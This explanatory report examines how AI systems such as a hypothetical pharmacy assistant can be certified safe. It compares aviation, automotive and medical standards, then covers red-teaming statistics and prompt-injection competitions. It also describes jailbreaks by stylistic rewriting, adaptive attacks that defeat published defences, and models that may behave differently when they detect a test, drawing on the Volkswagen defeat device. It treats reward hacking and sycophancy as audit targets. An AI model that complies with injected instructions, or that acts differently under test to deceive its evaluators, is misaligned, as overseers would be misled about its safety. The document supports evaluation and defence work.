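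Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. Even if no crash on those miles had killed anyone, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, still above the rate for human drivers. Waymo also updated its software during those miles, so they cover more than one version. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that American companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so outsiders may not be able to calculate this bound for other firms.

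### Integrity levels and development rules

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the discipline of keeping the risk from malfunctioning control systems below a set level. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, each with a band of permitted failure probabilities. For a function that has to act at most once a year, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, the band is for the probability of failure each time the function is needed. For a function in frequent or constant use, it is for the probability of failure per hour. The amounts of testing in the table come from applying the rule of three to the upper limit of each band.

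| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | about 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

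Tests can support even level 4 for a shutdown system, because running 30,000 simulated emergencies is laborious but possible, but they cannot do so for a function in constant use. The pharmacy's dose blocker, the separate code that stops answers containing too high a dose, would fall on the hourly side of the table. If it failed once in 1,000 uses and customers triggered it ten times an hour, it would fail every 100 hours on average, 1,000 times as often as even level 1 allows.

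Engineers calculate these figures mostly from the measured failure rates of hardware parts, which wear out. Software does not, and Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that its failures are systematic, meaning they come from a fault in the design and recur until someone changes the design. She considers it infeasible to measure software safety through random failures. That seems too strong, because the inputs that trigger a fault arrive unpredictably, and Butler and Finelli's model gives the resulting failures a rate for this reason. But she is right that engineers could not tell from the rate which design decision to change.

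For software, IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development techniques, such as code reviews and restrictions on the programming language, with more of them at higher levels. Statistical testing is one of these techniques. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of the standard highly recommends it for validating level 4 software, while another part states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

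In aviation, the one-in-a-billion target that Littlewood and Strigini quote excludes software faults. Levy and Perl take the same figure from ARP 4754, a guideline for whole aircraft systems. Engineers use it to work out how critical each function is. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, then sets how rigorously software must be developed, based on the worst outcome that a fault in it could contribute to, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Level A software must meet 71 objectives and level D software 26, but none of these objectives is a measured failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard to show that its writers left out reliability prediction because they had no confidence in the available methods.

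Developers still test extensively under DO-178C, but they do so to check the code against its requirements. Every requirement needs tests, and every piece of code has to trace back to a requirement. Engineers also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If some code never runs during the tests, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. At level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the dose blocker stops an answer if the dose is high and the customer is either a child or pregnant. Four well-chosen tests can show this for all three conditions, while testing every combination would take eight.

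Levy and Perl say that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft was caused by a failure in software certified under this standard. That claim depends on what counts as a software failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to readings from a single faulty sensor. The software met its requirements, but the requirements themselves were dangerous, so tests derived from them could not have revealed the problem.

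Carmakers use ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could arise, and how easily a driver could keep control. The ratings determine a level from A to D. At level D, the standard gives a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, and for software it again prescribes methods.

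A car can also cause harm when nothing has malfunctioned. A camera system that fails to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun may be working as designed. For such cases, ISO 21448 requires makers to search for dangerous situations, change the design or restrict where the car may drive itself, and then test in further situations to support the claim that few dangerous ones remain undiscovered. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for machine learning, including how makers choose, check and document training data.

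UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard does not set a required number of test miles. An assessor checks whether the argument addresses a long list of hazards and whether the maker will keep measuring what could prove the argument wrong after launch. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a National Research Council report, recommended a similar approach for software in general. The council wanted developers to state their claims explicitly because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

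### Self-driving cars under the UN rules

The clearest recent example of this approach is the set of rules for fully automated driving that a UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2026. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the forum's Japanese co-chair presented the draft as relying more on safety management, the safety case and reports from use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The European Union's earlier approval rules for automated driving also add the maker's documentation and a safety management system to the tests, because automated driving systems are so complex.

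According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a driverless car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The maker must support this claim with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life. After launch, the maker must monitor and report how the cars perform, and each car must record safety-relevant data.

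The assessor also runs confirmatory tests. Under a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor would choose them based on what the car is supposed to do, where it may drive itself and what the maker claims in the safety case. If the maker claims that the car copes with a cyclist who swerves in heavy rain, the assessor can test exactly that, and one bad result would refute the claim. Some of the tests may be virtual, and an amendment that GlobalAutoRegs lists would require makers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation they use.

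Countries voted on the rules under two treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that members of a 1958 agreement accept one another's vehicle approvals, while the United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. UN News expected the rules to take effect after about a month, but the approval regulation under the 1958 agreement was not in force by early October. A United Nations treaty notice (2026) records that the draft arrived on 28 July and allows six months for objections, which fits the January 2027 date a UN official gave the news agency AFP.

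These rules demand much more of the assessor than checking a braking distance against a limit. Judging whether a thousand-page argument has a flaw takes expertise and independence from the maker. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA welcomes the rules as a beginning but warns against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

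### Medical devices that change after approval

Medical device regulators rely more on tests of behaviour. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI-enabled devices because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The maker of a program that marks possible tumours on scans typically runs it on scans with a known diagnosis and reports how many tumours it finds and how often it raises a false alarm. Some makers also compare doctors' readings with and without the program.

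Tests can establish more about programs that read medical scans because their error rates are higher. A few hundred scans are enough to measure a miss rate of 10% reasonably well, provided they resemble those from the hospitals that will use the program. A doctor who looks at the same scan may also catch what the program missed. The pharmacy assistant answers customers directly, so no one checks its answers first.

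The FDA also has a way to handle software changes. Under a 2022 law, a maker can include a plan for future changes in its application for a device. The plan describes each change, assesses the risks, and sets out how the maker will test the change and what results it must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

Such a plan suits limited changes, such as retraining the tumour program on images from another brand of scanner. The pharmacy could write a similar plan and release an update only if it passed tests on 3,000 new conversations. But when a supplier replaces the underlying language model, behaviour that nobody thought to include in the plan may also change.

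### Why learned systems fit these methods badly

DO-178C and similar standards assume that engineers can write down what the software must do and find the code that does it. Developers train neural networks largely because they cannot write down the rules. No engineer can specify line by line how to recognise a pedestrian, or point to the learned numbers in a language model that stop it from doubling a dose of the blood thinner warfarin.

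Code coverage, the share of code that tests run, is also a poor measure for neural networks. A network runs on a small amount of ordinary code that multiplies and adds the learned numbers, and a single question may exercise nearly all of it. The tests would then reach nearly full coverage after one conversation and reveal almost nothing about the next. Mathematical proof is not a workable alternative for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, according to Levy and Perl.

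Khlaaf sees a further obstacle in general-purpose models, which have no defined conditions of use. They have so many possible applications that she considers their overall risk impossible to evaluate. She proposes that developers borrow from automated driving the "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. The pharmacy could limit its assistant to questions about licensed medicines for adults. That limit would be harder to enforce than one on a car, which can detect snow and disable self-driving. The assistant would have to recognise from a few typed words that a customer is asking on behalf of a child.

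She also warns developers that a system can do what they intended and still be unsafe. An assistant that gives complete, friendly answers may meet all its requirements while helping someone misuse a medicine.

Engineers who defend the established approach reply that it never required a proven failure rate for software. They say it requires discipline, which developers can also apply to training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this learning assurance. Engineers write requirements for the data and for the measured performance of the trained network, then trace one to the other. If a car must recognise pedestrians at night, an assessor can check that the training and test sets contain enough pedestrians at night. This catches many mistakes, but it only links the requirement to the data. Engineers still have to test the network to find out what it learned from those images.

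Engineers can also surround the learned component with conventional software. A neural network might guide an aircraft towards the runway while a simple program compares the aircraft's position with the permitted approach path and alerts the pilot if it strays. The engineers can certify the simple program to the highest level and accept weaker evidence about the network. This works where they can define the danger with a few measurements, such as an aircraft's position or the size of a dose, but not for bad medical advice in general.

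Standards bodies are now trying to turn these replies into rules. EASA published its first proposal on the trustworthiness of AI for consultation in November 2025. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in America and Europe, have been drafting a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, mainly for networks that stop learning before certification. ISO and IEC have been developing a specification on AI and functional safety, TS 22440, based on a 2024 technical report. For road vehicles, a UN working group on AI plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An aircraft maker with a small vision network may soon have a recognised route to approval, but none of these documents provides a way to measure a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

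### The car that recognised the emissions test

All of these methods assume that a product behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, but Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during tests. American regulators approve new cars partly through laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers and follows a schedule of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. The schedule is public and always the same, so that laboratories can compare their results.

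Volkswagen's engine software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the time since the engine started and the air pressure. During a test on rollers, the wheels turn at changing speeds but nobody steers. When the signals matched a test, the software ran the emission controls in full. Otherwise it switched to a road setting that made the controls less effective, so the car released far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Running the controls in full all the time would have had drawbacks for the company, such as faster wear on filters or more frequent refills of exhaust-cleaning fluid.

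At first, the software did not reliably distinguish tests from road driving. Volkswagen's engineers came to suspect that some cars were staying in the test setting on the road and wearing out parts, so they added the steering-wheel signal to improve detection. The company installed the new software in cars already on the road and concealed its purpose. Some larger diesel engines instead used a timer to leave their cleaner setting about 23 minutes after starting, just as the main phases of the official test ended.

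The researchers whose work led to the discovery were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to find out how diesel cars performed on American roads. The team put portable measuring equipment in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove them in cities, on motorways and in the hills. They drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres on a trip between Los Angeles and Seattle.

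The Volkswagen Jetta and Passat both passed the emissions test on the California Air Resources Board's rollers, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit on most routes, which made it harder to blame the equipment or the driving for the Volkswagens' results.

The team published these results in May 2014. The results showed a large difference between laboratory and road emissions but not its cause, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the technical problems.

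California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found excess emissions on the road. They then repeated one part of the official laboratory test over and over, and emissions rose as the test went on. The regulators and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that the software contained a "defeat device", the legal term for a design that weakens emission controls in normal use.

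The EPA said about 482,000 cars in the United States emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen put the number of cars with such software at about 11 million worldwide. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion fine, on top of civil settlements of many billions more.

Defeat devices were already illegal, so regulators mainly changed how they looked for them. Within a week of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it would add unannounced tests under any conditions a driver might reasonably encounter. The European Union was already preparing on-road tests before the scandal and made them binding for new car types from September 2017. At first a diesel car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. The EU has since reduced this factor to 1.1, to allow for inaccuracy in portable equipment. It has also given the European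 Commission power to check cars already on sale and to fine makers up to €30,000 per car.

The European road test must include city, country and motorway driving, within set ranges of temperature and altitude. A carmaker could in principle optimise for those ranges, though a test that looks like an ordinary drive is harder to recognise.

### What carries over to a system that learned to tell the difference

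A learned system can behave differently in tests and in use even if no engineer programmed it to recognise tests. Training may produce this difference if test inputs look different from real ones and the system learns to respond to whatever separates them. In the Volkswagen case, a few signals unrelated to pollution were enough to identify the test, and they came from the features that made the test repeatable. For the pharmacy assistant, the equivalent signals might be perfect spelling or a customer who states age, weight and medicines in the first line.

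The method of detection also applies to AI systems. West Virginia's team worked without access to the software by measuring the same quantity in the laboratory and on the road and comparing the two. The pharmacy could likewise have pharmacists grade a random sample of customers' conversations, with the customers' consent, by the same rules as the test conversations, and compare the results. California's repeated schedule suggests a second approach, taking a test that the system passes and changing something that should not affect the result.

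Both would be harder for the pharmacy. Emissions can be measured on every kilometre, so a few trips in one car were enough to reveal an excess of 15 times or more, but dangerous advice is rare. If the assistant gave dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 test conversations and 35 of every 10,000 customer conversations, the excess would be as large as the Jetta's at its worst. Pharmacists would still have to grade about 850 customer conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and a single failure would not prove that the two rates differed. Graders may also judge a messy real conversation differently from a tidy test one, whereas a measuring instrument works the same way wherever it is used.

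The investigation would have gone differently with an AI model. Volkswagen's switch was code that engineers had written for a purpose, and investigators could find it, read it and question the people who knew about it. Refusing approval until the company explained itself worked because the company had an explanation. A developer whose model behaves differently in tests may not know that it does, and nobody at the company may be able to say which features of a conversation cause the difference.

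Repairs are also harder to verify in a model. An engineer who deletes a switch can check that it is gone, but a developer who retrains a model to behave the same in tests and in real use has to test it again. If the model has only become better at telling the new tests from real use, the results will still look like success. The law on defeat devices would also need changing, because it covers elements of a design, and a learned difference may not be something anyone designed. A regulator could limit the difference in behaviour, whatever its cause, as the EU does when it sets how far a car's emissions on the road may exceed the laboratory limit.

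## What does surviving a red team or an audit show?

The pharmacy's 1,000 test conversations contained only ordinary questions, so it might also hire two red-teamers for a week to try to get instructions for a fatal overdose from the assistant. Because red-teamers search for the worst case instead of drawing a random sample, their results depend on their skill, budget and access, and on when they stop. This is true even if they find nothing, which sounds more convincing than passing a test made up of ordinary questions.

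### How persistence changes the rate

Small chances add up over one attacker's many attempts, just as they do over many customers. If each attempt to trick the assistant has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, in 1,000 attempts and over 99% in 5,000. A report could truthfully give the attack success rate as 0.1% per attempt or as 63% per attacker who makes 1,000 attempts.

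Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next request will usually need fewer attempts. But if ordinary code blocks a certain answer every time, repeated attempts to get it won't improve the attacker's chances.

A red team's success rate also depends on when testers stop. Suppose a tester first succeeds on attempt 200 and stops, for a success rate of 0.5%. A second tester also first succeeds on attempt 200, but then tries 200 small variations of that attack, and half of them work. The second tester's success rate is about 25%, although the assistant is the same.

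### Why two published rates may not be comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately.

The first condition fails in a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. One had a success rate of 31% against a Llama 2 model, based on a single response to each harmful request. The other had a success rate of 89%, but the researchers had generated 392 responses to each request across 49 different settings and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success. With 392 responses, a request that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 98% of cases, so much of the gap could come from the difference in the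 number of responses.

Chouldechova and colleagues then put harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without a jailbreak, trying each one 50 times at a setting that makes the model's responses more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% in about 50 attempts. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repetition alone seems to have worked nearly as well as the best jailbreak.

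Attack success rates can also be wrong because of what testers ask. The earlier study's "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the study's ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Answering those two breaks no policy but still raises a model's attack success rate.

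Grading errors can make equally safe systems look different. In one example, attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, it catches 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The reported attack success rates are then 46% and 60%.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in practice in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. They reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They then used eight automated graders from this literature to judge the same responses from two older Llama models under the same attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One grader rated Llama 2 more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), although that difference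 could be due to chance. Another rated Llama 3 more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), largely because the grader flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. One of the researchers also annotated the responses by hand and found little difference between the models, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%.

However, all eight graders gave a second attack, which alters the model's internal activations, a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than they gave the first. The choice of grader therefore matters most when success rates are low, as they presumably will be for a product up for approval.

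### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one of the largest red-teaming exercises so far, a month-long competition run by Gray Swan, a company that hosts such contests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, sponsored it together with several AI companies. Participants attacked AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a database or a shop's payment system. They tried to make the agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Automated graders judged the attempts, and human experts decided appeals. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded.

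This event yields three very different success rates. About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. The average in the paper's table is 12.7%, because it counts successes per user session. Participants got every model to show each forbidden behaviour at least once, so the rate by that measure is 100% for every model.

Participants succeeded 5.7% of the time when they typed to the agent directly, but 27.1% of the time when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page or an email. A red team that only chats with the pharmacy's assistant would miss this second kind of attack, which could come through any website on the assistant's list of sources.

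Practice also helped. OpenAI's o3 joined the competition late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its success rate, presumably because participants already knew what worked. The organisers later selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single attempt produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them in most models.

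*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports lower success rates from a later competition, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models using only hidden instructions, and 8,648 succeeded. To count, an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison is fairer than most because the models faced the same contest, though participants may have put more effort into some models than others. Even 0.5% is not very reassuring, because if attempts were independent, an attacker would need only about 140 of them for an even chance of success.

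The organisers planned quarterly updates because fixed sets of attacks become obsolete. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week public contest against agents as companies deploy them. A success rate from an earlier round reflects the models and attackers of that time, so a certificate that cites it should give the date.

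### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A vendor might offer the pharmacy a filter that stops 99% of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable such figures are. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate filter, and others rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

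The original tests mostly used fixed collections of old attacks, or general-purpose attack programs with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. A program repeatedly proposed candidate attacks, scored how close each came to working, and revised the most promising. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Attackers' success rate against one defence rose from the 2% originally reported to 96%. Even the most resistant filter let through 71% of attacks. The original figures may have been accurate, but they came from attackers who did not adapt to the defence.

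Two of the results show how much access and skill matter. Against one of the hidden checks, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% with full information. On a selected subset of the tasks, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. If the pharmacy had bought only the automated search, it would have missed almost a third of the weaknesses that people found.

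Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no limit on the attackers' computing power, and they attacked each defence in isolation. Their attack success rates therefore show what a well-equipped attacker can do, which may be far more than a pharmacy's customers will try. They accept that filters are useful because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### Familiar requests in unfamiliar styles

Some attacks need neither adaptation nor much computing power. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), Galisai, Cifani and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests from an existing safety benchmark without changing their aim. It used five styles, including bureaucratic prose and theological debate. The researchers sent each request as a single message to 31 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without tailoring it to the model.

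The plain requests succeeded 3.84% of the time. The rewritten ones succeeded 37% to 65% of the time, depending on the style. A developer who tested only the plain requests could have reported a low failure rate and been right about those requests.

Rewritten requests succeeded 9.2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30.2% against GPT-5.4 and 81.0% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For harmful health advice, the category closest to the pharmacy's, the rates were 2.1%, 26.1% and 74.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had no failures in that category, but judging by the percentages, each model probably received fewer than 50 such requests, so its true failure rate on requests of this kind could still be about 6%.

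The grading probably makes the rates too high. Three of the tested models graded the responses, and Galisai and colleagues instructed them to mark uncertain cases as unsafe. The grading prompt included the response but not the request. The same rules applied to the plain requests, so strict grading can't explain the whole gap. It may explain part of it, because a long essay on an invented theological dispute is harder to grade with certainty than a flat refusal.

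### When one model audits another

Expert attackers are expensive to hire, so developers increasingly use models to test other models. In Petri, a widely used open-source tool, an auditor model generates a scenario and simulates everyone and everything in it except the model under test. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the unwanted behaviour appeared. An automated audit can run hundreds of scenarios overnight.

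In *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues examined how much the scores depend on what the auditor has read beforehand. They used two auditors and two target models, all on coding tasks, and looked for three behaviours, including reward hacking, in which a model uses an unintended workaround to complete a task that cannot be done properly. In some audits, the auditor got no extra material. In others, it got a real codebase as inspiration, or transcripts of the target model taking a related benchmark, along with the benchmark's abstract. The table shows the average reward-hacking scores, almost all based on 20 audits each.

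| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 audits Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 audits DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol audits Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol audits DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

Grok 4.5 as a target could thus score anywhere from 1.3 to 9.1. Even when the auditor was given no extra material to read, Grok's score fell from 4.8 to 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol did the auditing. A company could therefore get a good result, deliberately or by accident, through its choice of auditor and of what the auditor reads.

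Most of the increase in the last column seems to come from the abstract. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditors the abstract without any transcripts, the scores rose nearly as much. The increase disappeared when they described reward hacking to the auditors in different terms. For the other two behaviours, harmful compliance and sycophancy, neither kind of material had a consistent effect. Slater and colleagues used no human judges, and their results may not hold outside coding.

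The codebase result has two possible explanations, with opposite consequences for a certifier. The codebase may have limited the auditor to a scenario where reward hacking was hard to provoke, and the low score would then reflect a weaker audit. Or the codebase may have made the scenario more realistic, and the target may behave better in realistic settings. The low score would then be closer to how the target will behave for users. Slater and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

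Safeguards can also stop an automated auditor from doing its job. In the tests for harmful compliance, OpenAI's safeguards blocked many of GPT-5.6 Sol's audits as a possible cybersecurity risk, so Slater and colleagues had to leave that auditor out of the analysis. An assessor who counted the blocked audits as clean would have been reassured without evidence.

### What a failed search supports

Suppose the pharmacy's two testers made 2,000 attempts in their week and never got an overdose recipe. That result supports the claim that this team found nothing with its access and budget, but not that there is nothing to find or that a different team would also fail.

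The 2,000 attempts count as a single trial because each built on the ones before it. Kaur warns against applying the rule of three to them and claiming a success rate below 0.15%. A second trial would need new testers who start from scratch. After one trial in which no attack succeeds, the chance that such a campaign succeeds could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence.

A failed search can be stronger evidence if the assessor knows how good the searchers are. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. An assessor who started with a 50% probability that the assistant was dangerous could lower it to 10% after one failed campaign. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because the grader flags harmless answers, the probability falls only to 40%. The attack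 success rate against dangerous models is 90% in both cases, so the assessor can't use it to tell which campaign was more informative.

Kaur recommends estimating the first of these figures with a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. The pharmacy could give its testers a second assistant that reveals overdose recipes under some unusual condition and see whether they find the flaw. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never report how often their red teams catch them. The method is limited because a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

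### The case for red-teaming

Red-teaming is still worth paying for, because a successful attack reveals a real failure, whatever the success rate. The developer can reproduce the failure, fix it and run the same attack again. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt this use of red-teaming from their criticism, because it doesn't require a success rate. The retest should also include new variations of the attack, since several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had been trained on earlier attacks.

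Defenders can also point out that attacks now take longer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, for two models released six months apart, AISI's experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. Computer Weekly reports that, over several generations of models, AISI went from needing minutes to needing several hours to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the British government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, notes that protection varies between companies.

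This is real evidence of progress, but the number of hours experts need to break a system is an imperfect measure of its safety. If one team breaks in after ten hours, someone else may know a quicker way. The effort also falls mainly on the first attacker. Once a working method is online, the next person can copy it in a minute, and the competition results suggest that it may work on other models too. If the pharmacy's assistant takes experts ten hours to break, it is probably safe from a teenager with one evening to spare, but only until someone posts a working method.

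## Is the system robust, or did it fail to notice what was being tested?

A red team may fail to break the pharmacy's assistant because the team lacked skill or time, or because the assistant never detected what the team was doing. Suppose the testers upload 200 forged doctor's notes that urge a triple dose, and the assistant recommends the normal dose every time. The testers will probably record it as robust to forged notes, even if it could not read them.

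A system whose behaviour stays stable under pressure is actively robust if it detected the pressure and withstood it, and accidentally robust if it did not detect the pressure. The system passes the test either way, but the two kinds of robustness support different predictions.

| Pressure registered? | Behaviour changed? | Under stronger pressure | In a more perceptive successor |
|---|---|---|---|
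| Yes | No (active robustness) | Probably holds, up to a limit the test did not reach | Probably holds, if training has not altered the response |
| No | No (accidental robustness) | Unknown once the pressure is strong enough to register | Unknown, because the test never exercised its resistance |
| Yes | Yes | Probably changes more | Probably still changes, perhaps under weaker pressure |
| No | Yes | Hard to predict, since a side effect of the pressure caused the change | Hard to predict |

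Accidental robustness does protect customers until an update improves the assistant's reading, because the assistant can't be misled by a note it can't read. The pharmacy could make this protection permanent by disabling photo uploads.

The rule of three shows how much unreadable notes weaken the evidence. If the assistant read all 200 notes and obeyed none, we can be 95% confident that it would obey at most about 1.5% of such notes. If it could read only 40 of them, only those 40 tested its resistance, and the bound rises to 7.2%. A successor that reads every note might then obey as many as one in 14, even if the hard-to-read notes are no more persuasive than the others.

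### Three models and a sceptical user

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) investigated whether language models back away from established science when a user doubts it. This would be a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The study covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and used three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each has 7 to 8 billion parameters (learned numbers), which is small by current standards.

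Some prompts were questions about an established fact, such as whether human activity is the main cause of recent warming. Others contained a common myth that the model should correct. Cheon kept the question the same and varied the user's attitude between neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical and strongly sceptical. The concerned user was a control, since a model that reacts to any opinionated user should also react to concern. Cheon collected 135,000 responses, using several paraphrases and framings of each question.

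A grader scored the responses from 0 to 3, and the scores were almost the same at every level, so Cheon also measured how often the models used phrases that assert the scientific consensus. On climate change, Llama's rate rose from 0.066 with the neutral user to 0.185 with the strongly sceptical one. The rate rose by 0.054 in Qwen, which mostly softened its tone while keeping its position, and by only 0.002 in Mistral. The concerned user had almost no effect on any of the models. None of them began to present settled science as an open debate, so a test that checked only whether they abandoned the consensus would have passed all three.

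Cheon then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a given piece of information in a model's internal activations. In Llama and Qwen, the probes perfectly separated strongly sceptical prompts from neutral ones. In Mistral, the best probe was 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Cheon concluded that Mistral had largely failed to represent the user's scepticism, rather than resisting it.

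Mistral did not remain stable when the user grew more sceptical over five turns and ended with conspiracy theories. Its average assertiveness rose by 0.17. Llama's average barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54, but it became less assertive about facts (down 0.38) and more assertive when correcting myths (up 0.50).

The results also varied by topic. A strongly sceptical user made Llama's corrections of climate myths more assertive, by 0.133, but its corrections of vaccine myths less assertive, by 0.050. Qwen's increase in assertiveness was almost the same for vaccine facts as for climate facts.

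From these results Cheon draws a taxonomy with four categories:

- Active and consistent across topics: Qwen.
- Active but weaker on a new topic: Llama on vaccine facts.
- Active but reversed on a new topic: Llama on vaccine myths.
- Accidental: Mistral.

Llama appears twice because the categories describe how a model behaves on a particular topic. If a certifier had called Llama "robust to scepticism" based on the climate results, the certificate would have been wrong about vaccine myths.

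### How much the probes prove

The five-turn conversations do not support the taxonomy's suggestion that active robustness should last longer than accidental robustness. Qwen, the model in the best category, lost the most assertiveness (0.22). Mistral became firmer about climate science, which is hardly a safety failure. Cheon had few items per condition in this part of the study and does not treat the sizes of these changes as precise. The changes do show that a single turn was a poor guide to a longer conversation. The vaccine reversal is a drop in assertive phrasing and does not mean that Llama began to endorse myths.

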